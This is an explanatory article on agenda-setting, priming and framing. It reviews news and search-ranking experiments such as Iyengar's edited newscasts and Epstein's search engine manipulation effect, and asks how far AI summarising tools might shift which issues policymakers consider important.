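# How much AI intermediaries can shift what elites consider important

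## What it means to shift what someone considers important

Agenda-setting is the effect where more coverage of an issue makes people rate it as more important. Researchers first studied it in the news, and *Agenda-setting studies in public policy* (Baumgartner, Bevan and Sebők, 2026) follows the literature from a 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. Politicians, officials and their staff now also learn about the world through AI tools that search, summarise and draft for them. Like newspapers, these tools give some issues more space than others, so they could in principle have the same effect on policymakers.

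Suppose an adviser to an environment minister asks an AI assistant for the five most pressing problems in water policy. The assistant lists sewage spills, leaking pipes, drought, flood defences and household bills. It leaves out fertiliser seeping from farmland into groundwater, which a hydrologist might have ranked third. The adviser writes a memo on the five problems, and the minister reads it. Nobody has told either of them anything false or argued for a side, and the adviser probably knows how fertiliser gets into groundwater. But the omission may change how important she considers groundwater compared with the other issues on her desk.

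### Importance, opinion, knowledge and action

Issue importance is how much a person says or shows that an issue matters compared with others. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for the political science site Good Authority (2024), note that people have limited time and attention, so caring more about one issue can mean caring less about another. A summer of floods can push crime down a voter's list even if crime is as bad as before.

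How important someone considers an issue is distinct from their opinion on it, their knowledge of it and their actions on it. Two advisers may both favour tighter limits on fertiliser while only one of them would devote the minister's week to it. A person can understand a problem well and still rank it last. An adviser may think groundwater is urgent but leave it out of the memo because the minister dislikes the topic.

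Models of voting make the line between importance and opinion exact. In the version that Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out, voter *i*'s satisfaction with a politician is

U_i = a + B × Σ_j b_ij |S_ij − Q_j|

where S_ij is the voter's position on issue *j*, Q_j is the politician's position on it, and b_ij is the weight the voter gives that issue. (Wlezien also allows the distance to carry an exponent.) B is negative, because distance lowers satisfaction, and each voter's weights add up to 1. Persuasion changes S. A shift in importance changes b.

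Suppose a voter stands 1 point from the president on taxes and 5 points away on the environment. If the voter gives taxes a weight of 0.8 and the environment 0.2, the weighted distance between them is 1.8. If the voter comes to weight the two issues equally, the distance rises to 3.0, and the president becomes less appealing to the voter even though neither has changed position on either issue.

Importance is related to salience, which is how prominent an issue or argument is in a text or in a person's mind. The two differ more often than everyday speech suggests. *Do Polarized Issues Carry More Weight in Voter Decision-Making?* (Alvarez and Morrier, 2025) reserves salience for the attention that political actors give an issue and importance for its effect on voters' choices. Messages about sewage can fill the adviser's inbox for a week, making the issue highly salient there, without giving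 it any more influence on what she recommends.

### Agenda-setting, priming and framing

The water list can produce three effects. One is agenda-setting, in which the adviser reads a month of briefings that lead with sewage and never mention groundwater, and then rates sewage as more important than she did before.

Priming occurs when attention to an issue makes people give it more weight in judging leaders or policies. Some weeks later, the adviser has to assess the head of the water regulator. Spills come to mind first, so she judges him mainly on those and gives little weight to his good record on protecting wells. In the voting model, this is a change in b, applied here to judging a person.

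Framing changes how people respond to an issue through the wording used or the aspect stressed. The assistant might attribute the spills to underinvestment by water companies, which points the adviser towards fines, or to heavier rain falling on old drains, which points her towards public works. In either case, sewage may keep the same place in her ranking.

Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, say that agenda-setting affects whether we think about an issue, while framing affects how we think about it. They argue that agenda-setting and priming work through accessibility: an issue that people have recently spent time processing is easier to recall, whatever the message said about it. Framing works through applicability: a message connects two ideas and the audience accepts the connection. Their example is a news story suggesting that people should decide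 whether taxes should go up or down by thinking about unemployment. They also suggest that mere exposure may be enough for agenda-setting, whereas framing probably needs a reader who is paying attention. If that is right, an adviser who only skims a list of issues is more open to agenda-setting than to framing.

Researchers disagree about whether framing is separate from agenda-setting. McCombs treats framing as "second-level" agenda-setting, because stressing one aspect of an issue makes that aspect more salient. Scheufele and Tewksbury grant that the idea has merit but report that many researchers reject it, because the two effects rest on different psychological processes. An AI summary that gives four sentences to the cost of new drains and one to public health changes the salience of arguments within an issue, which could be classed as either agenda-setting or framing. News experiments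 have produced both agenda-setting and priming, and psychology has its own tradition of framing experiments.

### What an AI intermediary does

An AI intermediary is an AI system that selects, orders, summarises or phrases the information a person receives. Most tools do several of these at once.

The water example is a case of selecting, because the adviser saw five problems out of dozens. Selecting is the hardest of the four operations for a recipient to notice, because they would need their own list of problems to compare with the one they received.

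A list has a ranking bias when it places one viewpoint or candidate nearer the top. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, who ran experiments on biased search results, called the resulting change in preferences the search engine manipulation effect (SEME). Two mechanisms could explain this change. One is an order effect, in which readers give more weight to higher-ranked results. The other is an exposure effect, in which readers adopt the view expressed by most of the documents they read. A reader who opens only the top three results, all from one side, could show an exposure effect even if they give no weight to rank.

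Summarising determines which parts of a document reach the reader. An assistant may list an inspectorate's eighty-page report as a source but omit its chapter on wells from a one-paragraph summary. Wording is the choice of terms, such as "sewage dumping" or "storm overflow events" for the same discharge. Selecting and ordering mostly affect agenda-setting, wording mostly affects framing, and summarising can affect either.

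Newspaper editors and ministers' private secretaries have always done all four. One difference is that people know who they are. In *The Death of Policy Process Theories?*, Lemor argues that the standard theories of policymaking rest on two unstated assumptions, that humans produce political information and that identifiable gatekeepers filter it. Lemor argues that language models break both, and concludes that the theories are dying. That conclusion seems too strong for the argument, but the point about gatekeepers does apply to the adviser. A private secretary who strikes groundwater from a list has made a decision and can answer for it, whereas when the assistant omits it, quite possibly nobody decided that it should.

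### Elites and the shortage of attention

"Elites" here means people whose attention affects policy: elected politicians, ministers, senior officials and the staff who brief them. "Policymakers" refers to the same group. Staff are included because they condense what they read into briefings for ministers.

These people do not lack information. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay (excerpted in Conversable Economist, 2015) that information consumes the attention of those who receive it, so an abundance of information leaves them short of attention. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's story of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry replaced them with much faster line printers, but apparently nobody considered whether the officials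 who received the messages, including the foreign minister, could read that much more.

Simon's test for any information system was whether it takes in more information than it puts out, because only then does it save the organisation attention. An assistant that condenses several hundred documents into five lines easily passes. But condensing the documents also removed groundwater from the summary, and if the adviser checked everything the tool discarded, they would lose the attention it saved.

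In *The Politics of Attention*, Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner (2005) built a theory of government on this shortage of attention. They write that agencies, interest groups, think tanks and researchers constantly bombard American policymakers, whose main task is therefore winnowing, or setting aside for now the problems that can wait. Attending to one problem uses up agenda space that another could have had, so a warning that would lead to action in a quiet month may lead to none in a crowded one. In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, Lewallen (2024) describes the bottleneck as a "serial shift", when an institution that has been handling many issues at once, in committees or bureaus, turns to a single one to decide it.

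Two features of government limit the effect of an omission. First, Jones and Baumgartner stress that institutions process many matters in parallel, most of them in specialist communities. Groundwater engineers will keep monitoring wells even if the minister's memo leaves groundwater out, but the memo's contents matter when groundwater has to compete for the minister's own time. Second, policymakers have competing sources of information, some of which legislatures created because they did not trust the executive's figures. A hydrologists' association can also phone the minister's adviser, though this protection is weaker if the association's letter also reaches the adviser as one line in an AI summary of the week's mail.

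### From the tool's output to the institution's decision

Any claim that an AI tool influences policy has to pass through four links:

1. What the tool emphasises. Across many similar requests, the assistant puts sewage in its list far more often than groundwater.
2. What the person sees. The adviser reads the list, or the top half of it, and perhaps little else on the subject.
3. What the person thinks important. Her own ranking of water problems moves.
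4. What the institution does. The ministry schedules a bill, a hearing or a budget line for sewage, and none for groundwater.

Evidence that media coverage affects public opinion does not show that it affects policy. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) criticizes decades of media research for finding effects on opinion but not examining the connection to policy. It cites Wolfe's own work on bills in the US Congress, where media coverage influenced how quickly a bill became law but had no direct effect on how likely it was to pass.

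Institutions can also bypass the third link. Political agenda-setting is the agenda-setting effect on politicians and institutions, seen in what they attend to or act on. A minister may give a speech on sewage because she expects voters to have read about it, even if her private ranking of issues hasn't changed. The effect would show up in a study of her speeches but not in one that measured only her beliefs.

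The sequence can also run in reverse, with policymaking drawing attention to an issue. Wolfe and colleagues describe how rising crime in America in the mid-1980s drew media and public attention, which led to more policymaking, which drew more attention. This cycle continued after the crime rate had stopped rising. AI tools could become part of such a loop, since the texts they summarise include ministers' speeches and new bills.

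### Measuring importance

Each link needs its own measurement. For the first, researchers can count the issues in a tool's output. For the second, they can record clicks and reading time, which show what a person attended to but not whether she thought it mattered. For the fourth, they can count parliamentary questions, hearings, bills and spending. Asking a parliamentary question takes some effort and uses up an opportunity to ask about something else, so it is better evidence of priority than a click, though a party whip or a lobbyist may have suggested the question.

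The third link, importance in the mind, is the hardest to measure. One method is to ask people to rate issues. In *Preceding issue salience and agenda-setting*, an experiment with Belgian voters, participants rated how important each issue was to their vote, from 1 (totally unimportant) to 5 (very important). Ratings pick up small changes on each issue separately, but, as Kustov and Dennison note, a respondent can call everything very important.

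The main alternative is an open-ended question. The survey behind WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* has asked 10,492 people since 2023 to name, in their own words, the single most important problem facing the country. Respondents have to choose, and no researcher's list steers them. But Wlezien objects that the answers mix how important an issue is with how bad the situation is. Suppose a person gives national security a weight of 0.4 and transport a weight of 0.1, and the gap between what she wants and what she has is 1 for security and 8 for transport. Multiplying weight by gap gives 0.4 for security and 0.8 for transport, so she will name transport, though she cares four times as much about security. Wlezien found that in American polls from 1973 to 2000, mentions of the economy rose as the economy weakened. Changing "problem" to "issue" in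 the question hardly helps. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) got strikingly similar answers with both wordings and concluded that a good measure remains elusive. The adviser's request for the "most pressing" problems has the same ambiguity.

Researchers can also infer importance from choices. Alvarez and Morrier asked 2,109 registered American voters whether they agreed with 19 policy proposals, then had them choose one candidate from each of six pairs of invented candidates with randomly assigned positions on two proposals. They measured an issue's importance as the probability that a voter chose a candidate who agreed with them on it, minus the probability that the voter chose one who disagreed. This does not rely on people's accounts of their own motives, which may be inaccurate.

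Because these scales differ, researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SDs), which measure the typical spread of answers in a group. In the Belgian experiment, a short news item about defence raised defence's average rating by 0.28 points. Suppose five people gave ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their average is 3, and the squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The mean of those squares is 2, and its square root gives an SD of about 1.4, so a rise of 0.28 points is about 0.2 SD. If the five had answered 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the SD would be about 0.63 and the same rise would be about 0.44 SD. An effect in SDs therefore depends on how much people initially disagreed as well as how far they moved.

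Epstein and Robertson use a different unit, vote manipulation power (VMP), which is the percentage increase in the favoured candidate's supporters across all the groups shown biased search results. If 50 of 100 participants support that candidate before seeing the results and 60 do afterwards, the VMP is 20 percent, while support has risen by 10 percentage points.

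## News experiments on agenda-setting and priming

Research on agenda-setting began with a study of the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and measured how much attention those voters' news media gave to each issue. Their results, published in 1972, showed that the voters' ranking of the issues closely matched the media's ranking by coverage.

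A rank correlation expresses this kind of match as one number, where +1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Its formula is

1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of issues and d is the gap between an issue's place in one ranking and its place in the other. If newspapers and voters rank five issues identically except that they swap the top two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. McCombs reports that the vast majority of later comparisons between media and public rankings gave +0.50 or better. For the whole of the 1960s, the correlation between news magazines' coverage and the problems people named to Gallup's pollsters was +0.78.

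McCombs reads these figures as a substantial degree of influence, but a correlation cannot show whether coverage influenced the public or the reverse. Editors need readers, so they may cover what readers already worry about. A war can increase both coverage and public concern without either causing the other. The figures also describe whole communities, so the voters who named crime as a concern may not have been the ones who read about it. Tracking coverage and concern over several years shows which changed first, but it doesn't rule out an outside cause. For example, prices might rise in March, newspapers might report it in April and voters might complain in May, mostly because of their grocery bills rather than the coverage.

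### Edited newscasts

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) edited television newscasts to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of events, in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to come to converted offices at Yale on six consecutive days. On the first day, participants rated the importance of eight national problems as part of a questionnaire. On each of the next four days, they watched what they believed was the previous evening's network newscast. The researchers had replaced some stories in the middle of the programme with genuine older ones about a chosen problem. Participants rated the problems again 24 hours after the last broadcast.

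In the November 1980 experiment, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defence, totalling 18 minutes, and 15 people saw none. In February 1981, three groups of 14 or 15 people each saw between 15 and 21 minutes of stories on one problem, either defence, pollution or inflation. The researchers cut stories about the other two problems from each group's newscasts.

Four questions measured the importance of each problem, and the answers added up to a score between 4 and 20. The researchers used people's scores on the first day to predict their scores on the last, then calculated how far each person ended above or below the prediction. In November, the group that saw defence stories ended 0.90 points above the prediction for defence, and the other group ended 0.79 below it. None of the other seven problems moved significantly. The February results were:

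| Problem rated | Saw pollution stories | Saw inflation stories | Saw defence stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | +1.53 | −0.71 | −0.23 |
| Inflation | −0.11 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Defence | −0.44 | −0.34 | +0.76 |

Pollution rose from fifth to second place in importance among viewers who saw pollution stories. Defence rose from sixth to second in the November experiment and from sixth to fourth in the February one. Inflation did not move. Iyengar and colleagues attributed this to its starting score of 18.5 out of 20, which left almost no room for a rise.

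The gap between viewers who saw a problem covered and those who did not was about 1.7 points for defence in November, 1.2 for defence in February and 2.0 for pollution, or 7 to 13 percent of the scale's 16-point range. In the Belgian experiment described earlier, a short news item raised defence's rating by 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7 percent of the range. The comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things, but both effects are modest. A modest shift can still move an issue several places in a ranking when many issues have similar scores.

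These groups were very small, and the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions rather than individuals to each condition, so the results are less certain than the number of participants suggests. The importance score also measured more than importance. One of its questions asked whether the government should do more about the problem even if that meant higher taxes, and another asked how often the participant talked about it. Some of the rise in the score could therefore reflect support for spending, or a week of conversation about the news.

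The comparison was also between steady coverage and no coverage, so it tests omission well but is a poor guide to the effect of one extra story. Iyengar and Kinder then ran a longer series of experiments that changed the order and emphasis of stories. *News That Matters*, their book, reports the same pattern, with issues becoming more important to viewers when they get extended coverage and less important when the news ignores them.

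The Yale researchers also examined why some viewers shifted more than others. Viewers who remembered more stories about a problem did not shift more, as they should have if coverage works by teaching people about the problem. The correlation between the number of stories recalled and later importance, controlling for initial importance, was −0.13 in November and −0.20 in February, neither distinguishable from zero. In February, participants also listed their reactions to each story they remembered. Those who raised more objections (one viewer called a toxic waste story "overdone") shifted less, with a stronger correlation of −0.40. Political knowledge was the best predictor of raising objections.

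If this holds for both Iyengar and colleagues' viewers and policymakers, a minister's adviser should resist a slanted newscast better than the average voter in New Haven. But she can only object to what she sees. Viewers whose newscasts left out pollution had no story on toxic waste to dispute.

### Randomising the news itself

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, tested what happens when real news outlets publish articles, whereas in laboratory studies researchers choose what viewers watch. Over almost five years, they recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the final experiments.

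Each experiment began with one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or water. Two to five outlets agreed on a specific subject within it, and each wrote an article. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks that they expected to be equally quiet in that policy area and flipped a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish in. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual. The researchers compared weeks because the articles were open to the whole country, so they couldn't keep half the country from seeing them. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, and counted Twitter posts in the policy area for six days from publication.

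The outlets published an average of 10.66 articles in the policy area in publication weeks and 7.72 in the comparison weeks, so the treatment added about three articles. Posts in the policy area rose by 19.4 percent, or 4,442 posts, on the first day, and the increase shrank to roughly zero by the sixth.

The paper's headline figure of a 62.7 percent increase is the number of extra posts over all six days, 13,166, divided by the number of posts on one average day, which must have been about 21,000. Six average days would produce about 126,000 posts, so the increase over the whole period was 10.4 percent. This smaller percentage is closer to what most readers would understand by a rise in discussion over a week.

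The true effect could be much smaller or larger than King and colleagues estimated. To save money, they added experiments one at a time until their results passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They write that a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to about twice the estimate, though they consider values near the estimate the most likely. Stopping as soon as results are significant also tends to make an estimate somewhat too high.

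The page views do not easily explain how three articles led to so many posts. The team counted about 26,720 additional views, or two for each extra post, but very few readers of a news article go on to write about it. Some outlets did not share their figures, so the true number of views was higher. Most of the discussion also seems to have spread beyond the articles, since only about 570 extra posts were on their specific subject. For example, a post about a protest over immigration law can prompt replies about immigration in general from people who never opened the article.

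Social media posts are a poor measure of which issues people consider important. Someone who writes twice about immigration this week may still rank it below housing, and may be posting only to mock an article. Posting also doesn't force a choice between issues, as ranking does, because a person can post more about all of them at once. The number of people posting rose by 3,287 on the first day, so the increase did not come only from the same people posting more often, but nobody asked them which issues they thought mattered. The result is better evidence of what a politician's staff would see on social media than of the public's priorities.

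The choice of outlets and weeks also limits the result. Many of the named outlets, including *The Nation*, *Ms. Magazine* and *Truthout*, lean left, although the effect was similar for posts by Democrats and Republicans. The experiment also excluded weeks when the articles would have competed with a predictable big event. For larger outlets, the researchers describe a *New York Times* story on fracking and drinking water that preceded a one-day jump of more than 300 percent in discussion of water quality, but they picked out this single case afterwards, with no randomisation.

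### What readers of a reputable site took away

A later study co-authored by King gave much less support to the idea that news changes minds. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with readers of Focus Online, a large German news portal. The experiments had more than 15,000 participants in total and covered crime, unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap.

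Participants saw a copy of the homepage that they believed was the real one. The researchers had added either a true story or a false one, for example that crime had fallen or risen for the fifth year in a row. The story appeared either as news or as sponsored content from a site the researchers had invented. As soon as a participant clicked or scrolled, the page closed and three questions appeared, on a fact, an attitude and a policy. The researchers then told participants about the experiment and corrected the false stories.

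Among people shown the stories as news, 68.5 percent of those who saw the true story about crime said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 percent of those who saw the false one, a difference of 33.3 percentage points after a brief look at one page. When the same stories came from the invented sponsor, the difference was 23.7 points. But the stories had almost no effect on whether people felt safe walking alone after dark or supported facial recognition in public places. Results for the other three topics were similar.

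This does not contradict the Yale experiments, because Anand and colleagues did not test agenda-setting. Every participant in the crime experiment saw a story about crime, and the stories differed only in what they reported and where they appeared. An agenda-setting test would need a group that saw no crime story, and a question about how much crime matters compared with other issues. The German results do show that people's beliefs about a problem can change a lot without changing how concerned they are about it, at least in the first few minutes. An assistant that gives an official a wrong crime figure might therefore mislead her about crime without making it a higher priority for her.

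### Priming: changing the weights in a judgement

The Yale team also tested for priming. Issue weights affect ratings of a leader's performance much as they affect votes in the voting model. Suppose a voter gives the president 2 out of 10 on defence and 7 on the economy. With weights of 0.2 for defence and 0.8 for the economy, the overall rating is 0.4 + 5.6 = 6.0. After a week of news about defence, she weights the two equally, and the rating falls to 4.5 even though her opinion of the president's record on each issue hasn't changed.

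The same news can also help a leader. If she had rated the president 9 on defence, the change in weights would have raised the overall rating from 7.4 to 8.0. So whoever decides what to cover can help or hurt a leader without criticism or praise, provided they know where the leader's record is strong.

Researchers can't observe the weights directly, so they infer them from how closely people's ratings of the president on one issue track their overall ratings of him. If defence carries a lot of weight, people who think the president did badly on defence should also tend to rate him badly overall.

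In the February experiment, the correlation between ratings of Jimmy Carter's performance on defence and his overall performance was 0.88 among viewers of defence stories and 0.53 among everyone else. For pollution the figures were 0.63 and 0.42, and for inflation 0.63 and 0.39. Priming appeared weaker for judgements of Carter's competence and mostly disappeared for judgements of his integrity, roughly as the researchers had predicted. The November results were less consistent. Defence stories strengthened the correlation between defence ratings and overall performance but almost eliminated the correlation with competence, which fell from 0.58 to 0.03.

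Correlations among 15 people vary widely by chance. A standard test for comparing two correlations suggests that, of the links with overall performance, only the defence gap in February is larger than chance would readily produce. The consistent direction across the three issues is more persuasive than the result for any one issue. Iyengar and colleagues again found priming in a later pair of experiments, and it was stronger when the news portrayed the president as responsible for the problem.

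In November 1986, Americans learned that Reagan administration officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the money to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. *Altering the Foundations of Support for the President Through Priming* (Krosnick and Kinder, 1990) used the scandal to look for priming outside the laboratory. It drew on that year's National Election Study, which had interviewed some people before the disclosure and others after it. If media attention primes the public, opinions on Central America should have counted for more in judgements of Reagan after the disclosure.

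Krosnick and Kinder found that intervention in Central America counted for more in people's assessments of Reagan's performance after the disclosure that officials had secretly funded the Contras. The change was clearer among people who knew little about politics than among those who knew a lot, and stronger for assessments of Reagan's overall performance than of his character. This fits the Yale results well. But the disclosure was a new event as well as a burst of coverage. People who learned of it had good reason to give Central America more weight in judging the president, and might have done so after reading a single article.

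### Lenz's challenge

An issue may become more strongly linked to people's judgement of a politician because they give the issue more weight, or because they change their opinion on it to match a politician they already like. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, argued that much of the priming research had mistaken this change of opinion for priming.

In a hypothetical group of ten voters, five support the president and five oppose him. The president wants a new tariff, but few of the voters know this. Three people in each camp favour the tariff, so views of the tariff are unrelated to views of the president. The news then covers the tariff for a month, after which all five supporters and only one opponent favour it. The two views are now closely linked because four voters learned the president's position and changed their own views of the tariff, with two supporters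 coming to favour it and two opponents coming to oppose it. No one gave the tariff more weight in judging the president, but a researcher who surveyed different voters before and after the coverage would probably report priming.

Panel data, which come from interviewing the same people more than once, can separate the two explanations. The researcher tests whether each person's opinion of the tariff before the coverage predicts how their view of the president changes afterwards. If the coverage primes people, those who already disliked the tariff should come to like the president less. In the example they don't, because nobody's view of him has changed.

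Lenz reanalysed four supposed cases of priming in this way and found little evidence of it. Instead, coverage informed some people about the positions of parties or candidates, and these people often adopted their own side's position. In the voting model given earlier, this changes the voter's position S rather than the weight b, so it is a form of persuasion by the party.

The Yale experiments are only partly protected from this criticism. The researchers assigned the newscasts at random, so they can attribute a difference between groups to coverage, though with caution because the numbers were small. But random assignment doesn't show which rating changed. A viewer who already disliked Carter may have watched four days of stories about weak defences and then marked down his defence record to match, which would strengthen the correlation without any change in weights.

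Tesler (2015), in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, offered a way to reconcile the two sides by arguing that the effect of news coverage depends on how settled an attitude is. When news draws attention to something people feel firmly about, they tend to keep their attitude and give it more weight. If they have barely considered the subject, they tend to change their opinion to fit what they already believe. Predispositions such as religious commitment are usually firmer than opinions on a particular tariff, so Lenz could be right about many policy issues without disproving priming in general.

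A member of a parliamentary finance committee already knows her party's position on the main taxes and probably has firm views of her own. She has little to learn from coverage in the way Lenz describes, so if it affects her at all, Tesler's account suggests that it does so through priming. But the Yale experiments and the Iran-Contra study both suggest that knowledgeable people are harder to influence. On an unfamiliar subject, such as a new chemical in groundwater, she may be much more like an ordinary voter. Most of this research studied the public, so politicians' responses to news need separate experiments.

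### How long the effects last

Iyengar and colleagues measured perceived importance a day after the last newscast, so they could show that the effect lasted 24 hours but not how much longer. In the experiments with small outlets, page views of the articles fell by 95.7 percent between the first and sixth days, and the extra Twitter posts had nearly disappeared by then. These declines show that the articles kept people talking for only a few days, but someone could stop posting about water after three days and still consider it more important than before.

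We can learn little about the effect of steady coverage from a single burst. Suppose each day of news adds 0.1 points to an issue's importance rating, and half of the accumulated rise remains the next day. The total rise then approaches 0.2 points (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on) and stays there while the coverage continues. If nine-tenths remains each day, the rise approaches a full point. The effect of repeating the same emphasis every day therefore depends heavily on how fast people forget.

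A short-lived effect could still fit the long-run evidence. Iyengar and colleagues point out that television news returns every 24 hours or less, so an effect that lasts a day may never have time to fade. They also cite studies by Michael MacKuen, who found that public concern about problems such as crime and Vietnam followed changes in national coverage over two decades. Those studies cannot fully separate the effect of coverage from that of events, but they are compatible with an effect that coverage keeps renewing.

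### Whether fragmented media have weakened them

The Yale experiments took place when American viewers had few channels, and the researchers asked participants not to watch the network news at home. Today people can choose among thousands of outlets or avoid news altogether. This could weaken agenda-setting because fewer people might see any given story, or because each story might have less effect on those who see it.

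More recent evidence suggests that unfamiliar outlets are limited mainly because people avoid them. In a German experiment, a sponsor that nobody had heard of shifted factual beliefs about crime by 23.7 points, compared with 33.3 for the established site. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* reports that unfamiliar local and foreign outlets can influence opinion about as much as mainstream ones among people who see their coverage. Neither experiment measured issue importance, so both provide only indirect evidence about agenda-setting.

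Small outlets can also overcome some of the fragmentation by acting together. King and colleagues had two to five of them publish on the same subject at once, imitating how journalists follow one another onto a story, and the resulting discussion reached well beyond the outlets' readers. AI tools could concentrate attention even more if many people asked the same few models similar questions. A person who asks an AI tool for the day's main issues also has less chance to avoid an unfamiliar outlet, because the tool has already chosen the sources.

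## The 2015 search-ranking experiments and the size of their effects

A search engine orders web pages much as an editor orders stories. In one analysis of about 300 million clicks, a third went to the first result and 91.5 percent to the first page. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson (2015) tested whether changing that order could change votes. They ran five experiments with 4,556 participants and concluded that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by 20 percent or more. Epstein has since argued that Google decides elections, and he appended the full paper to his US Senate testimony, *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023).

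### Thirty pages in different orders

The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. Participants judged the two candidates for Australian prime minister in 2010, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, whom hardly any of them knew. They read a short biography of each candidate, rated both and said how they would vote. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine that listed 30 real web pages, six to a screen. Afterwards they again rated the candidates and said how they would vote.

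All participants could open the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. Three independent raters had scored how far each page favoured Gillard or Abbott. One group saw the most pro-Gillard pages first, then neutral pages, then pro-Abbott pages, with the strongest last. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither candidate. People spent most of their time on the first screen of results, so the groups probably read quite different material. Later experiments were therefore needed to separate the effect of the order itself from the effect of reading different pages.

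The researchers also tried to hide the bias by putting one page that favoured the other candidate near the top. They swapped the fourth result with the 27th in the second experiment, and the third result with the 28th in the third experiment. The share of people in the biased groups who showed no sign of noticing rose from 75 percent in the first experiment to 85 percent in the second and 100 percent in the third. These figures are probably too high, because the questionnaire asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" participants. Epstein and Robertson accept that they probably missed some people who noticed.

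The fourth experiment repeated the third with 2,100 Americans recruited online. They too knew little about Gillard and Abbott, and they spent about five minutes searching.

The fifth experiment took place during a real election. The researchers recruited 2,150 English-speaking voters in India's 2014 parliamentary elections who described themselves as undecided and had not yet voted. Each saw rankings that favoured one of the three main candidates, Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. On average, participants rated their familiarity with each candidate between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10, compared with 1.4 for the Australian candidates shown to participants in San Diego. The experiment had no control group with a neutral ranking.

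In all five experiments, participants said how much they liked and trusted each candidate and whom they would vote for, but nobody asked them which issues mattered. A page about Gillard's record on schools might win her a vote by improving a reader's opinion of her, by telling the reader where she stands, or by giving schools more weight in the choice. Only the last is priming, and all three would look the same in a vote count. The experiments are good evidence that ranking can influence people, but they give no direct estimate of how far it could move groundwater up a minister's list of problems.

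### Vote manipulation power

Epstein and Robertson summarised each experiment by its vote manipulation power (VMP). If x people in the biased groups support the candidate their rankings favour before the search, and x′ people do so afterwards, then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

In the first experiment, Gillard's supporters rose from 8 to 22 of the 34 people whose rankings favoured her. Abbott's rose from 23 to 24 of the 34 whose rankings favoured him. The total rose from 31 to 46, a gain of 15, so VMP was 15/31, or 48 percent. The table gives the same calculation for every experiment, and its last column divides the gain by the number of people who saw biased results.

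| Experiment | Supporters before | Supporters after | VMP | Gain as a share of everyone shown biased results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1% |
| San Diego, results 4 and 27 swapped | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9% |
| San Diego, results 3 and 28 swapped | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2% |
| Americans online | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Indian voters | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |

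The San Diego groups were too small for precise estimates. In the first experiment, 14 of the 15 extra votes came from the group whose rankings favoured Gillard, which happened to start with only 8 Gillard supporters, compared with 17 in the control group. A group that starts with unusually few supporters by chance will tend to gain some on a second vote, whatever it reads. Comparing only the final votes avoids this problem. Gillard ended with 22 supporters in the group whose rankings favoured her and 14 in the control group, a difference of 24 percentage points. Abbott ended with 24 in the group whose rankings favoured him and 20 in the control group, a difference of 12 points.

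The online experiment is much stronger evidence, because it had 700 people in each group. Gillard gained 172 votes where the rankings favoured her, and Abbott gained 88 where they favoured him. The control group also moved towards Gillard, by 44 votes, so some of her gain came from people learning about the two candidates. Subtracting that drift from her gain and adding it to his gives a ranking effect of 128 votes for Gillard and 132 for Abbott, or 18 to 19 percent of each group. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues later replicated the experiment in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2018) and found a similar shift, of 39.0 percent.

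The effect in India was much smaller. Familiarity with the candidates probably explains part of the difference. In the online American experiment, VMP was 38.7 percent among people who said they knew little about Gillard and Abbott and 19.3 percent among those who said they knew more. But the Indian voters were also in the middle of a campaign, chose among three candidates and read different pages. The researchers chose and ranked those pages with what they call a limited understanding of Indian politics. Midway through, they hired a local consultant and adjusted the rankings. VMP was 9.5 percent before the change and 12.3 percent after it.

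### Zweig's reanalysis

The computer scientist Katharina Zweig argued in *Watching the watchers* that VMP greatly exaggerates these effects. In India, the reported 10.6 percent comes from dividing 77 extra votes by a base of 728, but 2,150 people took part. Gandhi gained 29 votes among the 709 people whose rankings favoured him, Kejriwal 16 among 688 and Modi 32 among 753, so the net movement was between 2 and 4 percent of each group. Zweig also calculated the effect among only those who had initially preferred another candidate, since existing supporters cannot be won over. The rankings won over between 3 and 10 percent of them.

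Zweig mainly objects that VMP adds together the effects of favouring different candidates, although anyone manipulating a real election would favour only one. The arithmetic supports this. In a two-candidate experiment with equal groups that start evenly split, the two groups' initial supporters add up to the size of one group. Dividing the groups' combined gains by that number gives twice the average gain per group, which is why the online experiment's VMP of 37.1 percent is double its 18.6 percent gain.

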